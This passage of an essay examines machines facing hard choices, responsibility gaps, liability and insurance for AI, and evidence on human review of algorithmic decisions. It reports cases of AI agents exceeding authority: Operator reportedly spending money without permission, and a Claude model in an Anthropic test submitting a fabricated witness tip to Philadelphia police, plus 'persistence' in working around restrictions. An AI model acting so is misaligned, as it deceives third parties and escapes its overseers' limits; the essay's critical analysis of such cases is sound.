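The two sets rank law and philosophy differently, so the agent reports a hard choice. Their rankings still differ after the slight rise in pay, but both sets put law first after the large one. Both also rank the better-paid legal careers above the original. The agent therefore passes the small-improvement test, which a single weighted score fails.

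The designers must still decide which weights are permissible. If pay could count for only 49 to 51 per cent, a rise from 8 to 8.3 would be enough to make law the winner. The designers would be choosing the limits of a range instead of one exact trade-off, and those limits determine how often the agent asks for help.

Wang's method also fails to show why the weights disagree. It therefore cannot distinguish a hard choice from ignorance, which is his own criticism of measures of a model's uncertainty. The table would look the same if one set of weights were correct and nobody knew which. Only the designers' reasons for including both sets would distinguish the two cases.

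### Chang's proposal

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and ask for human input when they encounter one. She expects machines to keep making decisions for people and does not think a ban would work.

She is developing the idea with engineers in a one-year project that uses simplified models. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes how it might work in recruitment. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee instead of ranking them. The committee clarifies which values matter most to it, and its answer also shapes the system's later decisions. The team is also designing an app that would take people through the values at stake in their own choices and suggest commitments they could make.

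A commitment, in Chang's sense, creates a reason. The woman's existing reasons for each career have not settled the matter. If she puts her will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, she gains a new reason to become a philosopher, and she may then have more reason to do so than to become a lawyer. Someone else in her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer. A person can create reasons in this way only when her other reasons are on a par, so commitments cannot override everything else.

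Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else to accept it, and the woman can withdraw it if she finds she no longer cares. She can also drift, which means taking the easiest path or the one that pleases her parents without committing to it. Chang considers drifting rational too, but thinks people who commit make themselves who they are.

### Could a machine settle the choice instead?

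The simplest alternative is to let the machine pick at random. Chang accepts this when the difficulty comes from uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy. She denies that two options being on a par could ever justify tossing a coin, although a lack of time might. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona.

Wang seems right about small choices, and Chang's own view of drifting makes her position hard to defend. If the woman may rationally take up law because it is the easiest path, it is unclear why choosing it by coin toss would be irrational. Random choice can also be fairer, as when two patients have an equally urgent need for the same liver. A car that stopped to consult its passenger about every trade-off between comfort and speed would be useless and sometimes dangerous.

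A machine might instead commit on a person's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that robots lack the power to create reasons by an act of will, and doubt that designers or users could always exercise that power in advance for a robot that acts independently. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer suggested that machines which ignore parity would go wrong only in hard cases and still decide well in most others. Chang replied by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be good, but the child would become the person the parents wanted.

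The comparison is persuasive for careers and marriages but less so for choosing a toaster, which Chang also counts as a possible hard choice. Besides, people often come to care deeply about things they did not choose, including careers their parents pushed them into. A woman could let a machine choose between two good careers and then commit to the one it picked. She would still make the commitment herself, but the machine would have decided which career she had the chance to commit to.

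According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang said in a 2025 talk that machines can predict people's commitments, but that machines' values will drift away from ours if people do not actually make those commitments. Suppose the woman has nearly always put interest before money, and a system uses that record to enrol her in a philosophy course. On Chang's view, the prediction does not give her the reason a commitment would have, just as predicting that someone will promise to repay a debt does not bind them to repay it. The system would also hold her to her old pattern on the one occasion when she might have broken it. Most people would gladly accept a good prediction when choosing a restaurant, though.

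### Whether commitment is more than picking

All these replies assume that committing differs from picking an option and feeling strongly about it. There is an obvious reason to doubt this, because before the woman commits, she has no more reason to commit to excitement than to security. If she had, the careers would not have been on a par. So even if her commitment gives her a reason to choose one career, the commitment itself looks as arbitrary as a coin toss. Chang can answer that a commitment is a source of reasons and needs no prior reason. But that restates her theory, and it will not persuade anyone who doubts that people can create reasons by willing them.

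Commitment does make a difference after the choice. Suppose the woman becomes a philosopher and then receives an offer from a law firm that pays slightly less than the one she turned down. If the offer is still on a par with her philosophy job, she may take it. Later she may move to a philosophy post slightly worse than her first. Each move is permissible, but together they leave her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that commitments of the kind Chang describes prevent this by giving people a reason to stick to their choice.

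However, John Broome has a simpler remedy. By choosing philosophy over the first law firm, the woman also decided against any worse law firm, and she should keep to that decision unless she has changed her mind. A machine could follow the same rule by recording what it has turned down and refusing anything worse, so consistency over time does not require a special human power.

A simpler reason to leave some hard choices to the person concerned is that people are more likely to care about a career or marriage they chose themselves, and it goes better if they do. Researchers could test this psychological claim, and it does not depend on whether commitments create reasons. It covers far fewer cases than Chang has in mind, since how well a toaster serves its owner, for example, rarely depends on whether the owner cares about it.

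The argument from self-expression also gives little support to decisions by a hiring committee or a transplant board. If the board commits itself to shorter journeys for donated livers, a patient in a remote town may lose her chance of a transplant. She did not shape her own life by that choice, and the people who made it will not bear the consequences. Leaving such decisions to a board rather than a machine needs a different justification, such as the patient's ability to demand an explanation from the board's members.

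## Who answers for a decision and who bears its losses

Answering for a decision is different from bearing its losses, although people often call both "responsibility". For example, a patient may lose her chance of a liver because a transplant board has a rule that favours short transport distances. She can ask the board's members to explain the rule. They may have to defend it in public and could lose their seats over it, but she bears the risk of dying.

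### Five connections to a harm

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system set drug doses. One dose is ten times too high, and it damages a patient's kidneys. A manager had read two reports of the fault and left the system running. A court orders the hospital to pay £400,000, and its insurer covers all but £50,000 of that. Five different notions apply to the people and organisations involved:

| Notion | What it means | In the hospital |
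|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Being part of what brought it about | The dosing system, and the nurse who connected the pump |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame for it | The manager who ignored the reports |
| Accountability | Being obliged to explain the decision to others who can impose consequences | The chief executive, before the regulator |
| Legal liability | Being the one a court can punish or order to pay | The hospital |
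| Risk-bearing | Being the one on whom the loss falls | The insurer and the hospital for the money, and the patient for her health |

An uninsured builder who knowingly fits a faulty pipe and floods a client's house causes the damage, deserves the blame and has to pay. In the hospital, these roles are split between different parties. The nurse helped to cause the overdose, but she had no reason to doubt the figure on the pump. The chief executive may have started work the week before, but she still has to explain to the regulator what went wrong. The insurer pays most of the bill but answers for nothing, because it had no part in choosing the system and only agreed to cover such losses for a premium.

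An operator may also take the blame for something she could hardly control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin discusses a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. American accident investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. But Uber had given her the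 job of watching a car that seldom needed her to intervene, and Htin argues that people do this job badly.

Social workers who use software to assess families can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it before a tragedy, and for any bias it contains if they follow it. An employer can make people accountable for a system without giving them real control over it, but blaming them is fair only to the extent that they controlled it.

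### The argument on the IBM page

People who want to keep machines out of important decisions often share an image of a page supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image to a February 2017 tweet. The page reportedly turned up among a father's work papers, and a flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices often produced material that nobody archived.

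The argument is worth examining whoever wrote it. With its unstated first step, it goes like this:

1. Someone must be accountable for every management decision.
2. A computer can never be held accountable.
3. A computer must therefore never make a management decision.

The conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also answer for it, and organisations break that rule every day. A minister answers to parliament when an official wrongly refuses someone a pension. A courier company pays when one of its drivers carelessly hits a cyclist during a delivery.

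A person's responsibility for a proxy has limits. Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, imagines that Bill sends John to a council meeting to vote for him. John's vote counts as Bill's, and Bill is responsible for its consequences. But Bill is not responsible if John starts a fight at the meeting, because Bill only authorised him to vote.

AI agents can exceed their authority too. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without permission. A user who had asked an agent only to compare prices could fairly say that the purchase was not hers. John can answer for the fight himself, but an agent cannot answer for the purchase, so either its developer must answer for it or nobody will. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison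 and Xian, 2025) analyses such cases as a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another and may not do what the other wanted.

Even an agent that stays within its authority may have to guess. Sweeney discusses future online avatars that would act for people by predicting what they would do. In a situation its user never considered, an avatar may do something the user would never have done, and the user will be responsible for it.

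A defender of the IBM argument could amend it by pointing out that the minister can question the official, who can explain himself and cares about keeping his job. The person who made the decision can therefore be held accountable, whereas when a machine decides, only the people responsible for it can be. That difference is real, but it does not justify a ban. The owner of a machine can inspect its records, test it again and switch it off, which is sometimes more than an employer can do with a secretive employee. The amended argument instead supports letting a machine make an important decision only if some person has to answer for it and has the information and authority to do so.

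The second step is also open to dispute. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog argues that we hold people accountable only to change bad behaviour, and that training does this to AI systems. Training may well prevent the mistake from recurring. But accountability, as most organisations practise it, also gives other people the power to demand an explanation and impose consequences. A patient injured by a dosing system depends on the company to retrain it, and she needs someone there who has to reply to her.

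### The responsibility gap

If people can answer for decisions they did not make, it may still be unfair to blame them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn would create a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had enough knowledge of its behaviour and enough control over it.
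2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines usually have that knowledge and control.
3. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its makers nor its operators could have predicted or prevented.
4. When such behaviour does harm, it is unfair to hold any of them responsible.

Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. Three years later, Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied similar reasoning to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered, and he considered who could be responsible:

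- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make its own choices and sometimes choose badly.
- The commanding officer did not control which targets it chose.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. He concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because no one could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

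Both arguments conclude too quickly that nobody is responsible for a particular act if nobody could predict it. A developer that expects its system to make one harmful error in every 10,000 uses, and sells a million uses, should expect about a hundred harmful errors. It cannot predict which uses will go wrong, but it chose to accept that number of errors. An officer who sends an unpredictable weapon to a place where soldiers are surrendering has likewise chosen to risk their lives. It is fair to blame both for taking the risk, even if they did not choose the particular act.

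Some harms would remain after everyone had taken reasonable care, which is not new either. A vaccine that protects millions may seriously injure a few people, and many governments compensate them without looking for someone at fault. This kind of gap in responsibility is troubling only where we think someone ought to be to blame, which is why Sparrow's argument depends so heavily on his premise about war.

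In 2021, Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a responsibility gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as demanding reasons, expressing disapproval and making corrections, and he thinks people can extend it to new kinds of machine. When a dosing system injures a patient, for example, engineers can investigate why, correct the system or withdraw it. This covers much of what people want after an accident, but the patient may also want a sincere apology, which correcting a machine does not give her.

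John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that some are welcome in tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody. If a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it equally, she must let one of them die and may feel guilty about it for years. Letting a machine choose would spare her that. Danaher admits that delegation has drawbacks, and an obvious one is that officials may use the machine to hide their own failures. A health minister who refused to buy more ventilators should answer for the shortage, even if nobody has to answer for which patient received the last one.

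Lawyers also disagree about whether existing liability law can handle AI. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the common assumption that AI is too opaque and unpredictable for that law. A court can often order a company to pay without finding that anyone deserves blame, so victims can be compensated even when no one is morally responsible.

### Does bearing the risk improve a decision?

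Compensation helps the victim, and the prospect of paying it may also make people more careful. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for negligence that courts still use. Under it, someone is negligent if she fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a safety check costs £5,000 and removes a 1 per cent chance that an AI system will cause £1 million of damage. The check prevents £10,000 of damage on average, so the firm should pay for it. A firm that has to cover all the damage will do so out of self-interest. If it has to cover only 30 per cent, it expects to save just £3,000 and has a financial reason to skip the check.

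The incentive is too weak if the firm cannot pay in full. A firm with assets of £200,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected loss from liability is only £2,000. The incentive can also be too strong or encourage the wrong choice. If patients can sue a doctor for missing a cancer, but she gains nothing by sparing them an operation, she has a reason to operate too often. A manager who would lose her house if a project failed may turn it down, even though her company has hundreds of such projects and could easily bear the loss.

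Having to answer for a decision is a milder incentive than bearing its losses, and it too works only in some conditions. In a 1999 review of the experiments, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think harder and more self-critically when they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, cares how they reached the decision, and has views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that. An audience that looks only at results teaches people little, because a sound decision can turn out badly and a reckless one can turn out well.

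### Should the developer or the operator pay?

When an expert relies on an AI system and harms a client, a court could make either the expert or the system's developer pay. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares these two liability rules in a mathematical model. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm someone else. She can use an AI recommendation, which is correct if the system has sound information and otherwise no better than a coin toss. She can also pay to check it. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the expert cannot observe how much it has spent.

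Suppose an architect would earn £50,000 from a new design that has a 20 per cent chance of a flaw costing other people £1 million. Without advice she should stick to a proven design, because the expected harm of £200,000 exceeds what she would earn. An AI system that has sound information 80 per cent of the time then recommends the new design. The chance of a flaw falls to 2.7 per cent and the expected harm to £27,000, so the new design becomes worthwhile.

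However, 13.5 per cent of such recommendations are only guesses. Suppose the architect can identify every guess by checking, and uses the proven design in those cases. Checking is worth about £20,000 on average, so she should do it if it costs £5,000. If she is liable for the harm, she has good reason to check. But if the developer is liable and she does not care about her reputation, she earns £50,000 whether or not the building fails, so checking only costs her money.

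De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability gives the right incentives when the system's quality is fixed. Developer liability can make experts use AI to pass on the blame. It can also lead an expert who cares about her reputation to avoid a useful system, because she foresees that she won't bother to check it and will look bad when it fails.

When operators are liable, the developer no longer pays for mistakes. It then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because buyers cannot see how much it has invested. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making operators liable can be worthwhile only if it gets them to check the system and those checks are critical. Once the technology is accurate enough not to need checks, the developer should be liable.

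Progress before that point can make matters worse. When the basic technology improves, experts may stop checking while checks are still needed, and when experts get better at checking, the developer may spend less on accuracy. The model also includes a compromise, in which the expert escapes liability only if she supervised the system. This leaves even fewer cases in which operators should always pay, but it requires a court to be able to tell whether she did.

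These results concern simplified experts and developers and are not measurements of real ones. They still bear on the moral crumple zone, because the case for operator liability depends on the operator being able to check the system's output. Htin points out that a hospital may buy a diagnostic system because it finds patterns in scans that doctors cannot see. Making the doctor liable for the system's errors would give her a reason to avoid using it but would not enable her to catch them.

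The European Union has moved towards developer liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, covers AI systems. It makes producers strictly liable for defects, so a victim need not prove that the producer was careless. Htin writes that if an AI system is too complex for the victim to show how it caused the harm, courts must presume the link unless the producer rebuts it. De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU withdrew a separate proposal that would have presumed that operators were at fault.

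Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which he fears would discourage innovation and open-source development. If a harm is unexplained, he would presume that the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. This would give developers a clear target, but a developer could follow the standard in full and still accept more risk than the people it endangers would.

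### Agents with money and insurance

A legislature could let an AI agent hold its own money, as a limited company does, so that people it harmed could claim compensation from its account, although whoever funded the account would bear the loss. The agent would then have something to lose, which is Knight's condition for bearing uncertainty, but only formally. A company is careful with its assets because its managers and shareholders are afraid of losing them. Losing money will not make an agent careful unless its developers have trained it to protect its balance, and they could instead train it to avoid the harm directly. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) takes this more direct approach, treating AI agents as legal actors that bear duties and arguing for designing them to follow the law.

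Separate accounts would also let owners limit what they pay. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £2 million of damage, and its account holds £10,000. The expected damage is £20,000 a year, but the account covers only £100 of that on average, and victims bear the other £19,900. Many countries solve the same problem with motorists by requiring them to have insurance.

Insurance can restore some of the incentive that a separate account removes from an owner. If a £5,000 safety check would reduce the yearly premium by £8,000, the owner has a reason to pay for it. Htin notes that insurers also see accident data from many firms, so they may spot patterns that a single firm would miss or hide. But insurers need a record of similar cases to set the premium, and new kinds of agent do not have one.

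Insurers also need losses to be fairly independent. If 1,000 firms each have a separate 1 per cent chance of a £1 million loss each year, an insurer covering them all should expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than twenty. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer could face claims of £1 billion at once.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business cover that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Others sell cover for it. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI system performs well below its original standard. Such a policy suits judgements that can be checked. An insurer can test whether a chatbot's accuracy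 has fallen from 95 to 85 per cent, but it has no comparable test for whether a system is still dividing a budget fairly.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, an AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was a police page with a form for information about the case. The model filled in the form as a witness who recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page described no suspect, according to PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (2026).

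Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or submit anything "destructive". ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) explains that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model's tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic found it on 28 September while reviewing its test records and, according to the police, told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

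The model wrote and submitted the tip, but people made that possible by deciding to run the test on live websites and by writing instructions with a gap in them. Pennsylvania makes it an offence to pretend to give the police information about a crime when you know you have none. A person who typed the same words could have committed that offence, but nobody at Anthropic knew what the model was sending.

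The lie itself therefore falls into the responsibility gap Matthias described, but the test does not. The test's designers could have foreseen that an agent performing tasks on random pages would submit forms, and that some of them would matter to the people who received them. The designers did not have to foresee a murder case to be at fault for allowing those submissions.

Anthropic answered for the Philadelphia tip. It described the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It attributed most of the incidents in the report to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training. That explanation fits the tip poorly, since no instruction prohibited what the model did. Anthropic also said that the model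 seemed only to be producing example content for its task. This is more plausible, but the police received the same tip either way.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended the test on the day it found the tip, but took nine more days to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and demanded stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. Novaknown disputes that excuse, because the company already knew enough to stop the test on 28 September. Until Anthropic told them, the police did not know the tip existed, so they could not ask for an explanation. The form's name and contact fields were blank, and Anthropic's records linked the tip to the model, so the company controlled when anyone could hold it to account.

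The tip did so little damage that a court would have had almost no loss to allocate. The outcome of a more harmful case would be hard to predict. Drexel University's *When Interactions with AI cause harm, who is responsible?* (2025) notes that there has been little regulation of AI and that experts expect the courts to be the first to settle such questions.

If detectives had believed the tip, they would have wasted time on it, and they might have questioned an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. None of these people had any say in the test. No person had reviewed the tip, which went to spam for reasons officials did not explain, yet the police credited their human-review safeguards with limiting the damage.

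## What a human reviewer adds

Many organisations respond to worries about a machine's decisions by having a person check them. Suppose a benefits office uses software to assess claims, and an official has to approve every refusal. She might catch the software's mistakes, or be more lenient than its designers towards a claimant who missed a deadline because he was ill. She must also answer for the refusal if he appeals, and he may find a person's decision easier to accept. An official can provide some of these benefits without the others. If she signs every refusal without reading it, she catches no mistakes, but the claimant can still demand an explanation from her.

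### When an override helps

Overriding a machine makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine in the cases where they disagree. Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those mistakes but also overturns 90 of the 900 right answers. She was right in only 60 of the 150 cases where she overrode the machine, so the number of mistakes rises from 100 to 130.

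Her record sounds respectable, because she caught 60 per cent of the errors and spoiled only 10 per cent of the right answers. But there were nine times as many right answers to spoil. If the machine's error rate is e, and she corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share f of its right answers, she helps only when

c × e > f × (1 − e).

If a reviewer corrects 60 of the machine's 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, she reduces the total number of mistakes only if she overturns fewer than 60 of the 900 right answers, or about 7 per cent. This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve. If the machine made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrected 60 per cent of them and overturned 10 per cent of the right answers would correct 12 mistakes and add 98.

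A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine overall can still help if she overrides it selectively. If she insists on her own answer whenever they differ, her decisions replace the machine's, and she helps only if she is more accurate overall.

This count treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the 60 she corrected were missed cancers and the 90 she added were unnecessary biopsies, most patients would want to keep her.

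### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of results). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems.

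When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the combination reached 90 per cent. They were much worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and the combination reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

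Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two. A combination may still be a sensible precaution for an office that doesn't yet know whether its people or the AI would do better alone.

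### Trials with doctors

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and discussed the differences. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own. Both groups did better than doctors using the usual reference works, but neither did significantly better or worse than the AI alone.

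In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts, and could change their own. They got 521 of 736 answers right alone and 608 after seeing CORA's. However, the published counts imply that CORA alone was right 644 times. If we treat the doctors as CORA's reviewers, they corrected 31 of its 92 mistakes but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones, a net loss of 36 right answers.

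| | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Bird identification | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The two medical trials used written cases rather than live patients, and models well behind today's best. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout in the trial. With GPT-5, it answered 93 per cent of a larger set of questions correctly, which would leave a reviewer fewer mistakes to catch.

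### Trials in courts and child protection

Bail decisions are harder to score, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied an American city that assigned judges to cases almost at random, which let them estimate the missing outcomes. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation and often overrode it. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm while releasing the same share of defendants. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

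But one judge in ten beat the algorithm. In a survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money troubles, which the algorithm did not consider. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while out on bail.

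*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which chance determined whether the judge saw an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. Seeing them made the judge agree with the recommendation slightly more often, but did not make the decisions more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have tended to produce more mistakes than the judge made, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on criminal courts, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

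Child protection workers have made better use of algorithms. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some workers saw an algorithm's assessment when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21 per cent when workers had the assessment. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that supervisors in Northampton County who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and that there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Both trials show that an algorithm can help people, but they can't show what the people added, because no group of children had the algorithm decide alone.

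### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent, and even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 per cent to 46 per cent. A hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that made so many mistakes, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be rather than how often it does harm.

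Citations that appear to support an AI's wrong answer can lead a reviewer to give up a right one. In the CORA study, some doctors had the right answer when CORA had the wrong one. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. A citation might concern the right disease without establishing the answer.

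However, doctors do not always copy what an AI shows them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes who had received the chatbot's help. They did little better than chance, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its text wholesale.

Deferring to a good machine is also less harmful than it sounds. A reviewer who approved all 1,000 decisions in the earlier example would add nothing to accuracy, but she would leave only 100 mistakes in place, 30 fewer than the reviewer who tried to correct them.

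Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to catch mistakes, because they get less practice at deciding unaided. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22 per cent afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the drop suggests a loss of skill but doesn't prove it. In emergency medicine training, warnings about skill loss come mainly from opinion pieces and surveys, according to *Large language models in emergency medicine education*. Most experiments are too short to detect a decline. If skill does decline, a reviewer who meets the override condition when she starts may no longer meet it several years later.

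### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022, he argues that they do harm:

1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms in sensitive decisions on the condition that a person oversees them.
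2. People are mostly unable to do the oversight that the policies expect.
3. The policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without correcting their faults.
4. When something goes wrong, the government and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be watching, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

Working conditions are one reason for the second step. Overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, as Green says in Hindi (2025), in *Green*. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, software that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. Officially, caseworkers have the final say. But a research participant pointed out that a caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a report, which quality assurance staff check to see whether the disagreement was justified. If agreeing takes only a click, a tired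 caseworker has a reason to agree that is unrelated to the claim. The participant suggested time pressure only as a possibility, and nobody measured it.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the plan. His argument does not support governments removing reviewers while keeping the algorithms. The child protection trials are a partial exception to his second step, because the workers in them used an algorithm well. He could reply that he wants agencies to produce trials like these, and that few agencies do.

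### Better-designed review

One reply to Green is that governments should design oversight better. The trials give little support to one proposed design, in which reviewers commit to a view before they see the machine's. Doctors in the CORA study committed first and still abandoned correct answers. In the GPT-4 trial, doctors who committed first did about as well overall as those who saw the AI's opinion first, but scored 9 percentage points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. That may not be a fair test, because the AI seems to have been influenced by the doctors' answers despite instructions to work independently, so the doctors did not get an independent second opinion. Committing first may still help doctors keep their skills, which the trial did not measure.

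Selective referral, in which the reviewer sees only the cases where the machine is most likely to be wrong, looks more promising. Suppose the machine can pick out 200 of its 1,000 cases that contain 70 of its 100 mistakes. The reviewer from the earlier example, with the same rates of 60 and 10 per cent, now corrects 42 mistakes and spoils 13 of the 130 right answers. She reduces the total number of mistakes by 29 instead of increasing it by 30. She also reads a fifth as many files, so she has five times as long for each one.

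However, nobody checks the other 800 cases, which contain 30 mistakes. If the machine gives its highest confidence scores to the claims it gets wrong, referral will miss the worst errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as well as on their competence. An office could also send the reviewer a small random sample of the remaining cases to find out what she is missing.

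Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is consistent with the approach described here, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The bail study suggests choosing who reviews decisions as well as which cases they review. A court that let only the most accurate tenth of its judges override the algorithm would gain from their discretion and avoid the losses caused by other judges' overrides, although the other judges would probably object.

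Reviewers also need the means to disagree. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, list time, information, incentives and mental engagement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that training should include cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not damage a reviewer's career. To know whether these sensible recommendations worked, an organisation still has to count the wrong answers its reviewers corrected and the right answers they spoiled.

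### Values and attitudes to risk

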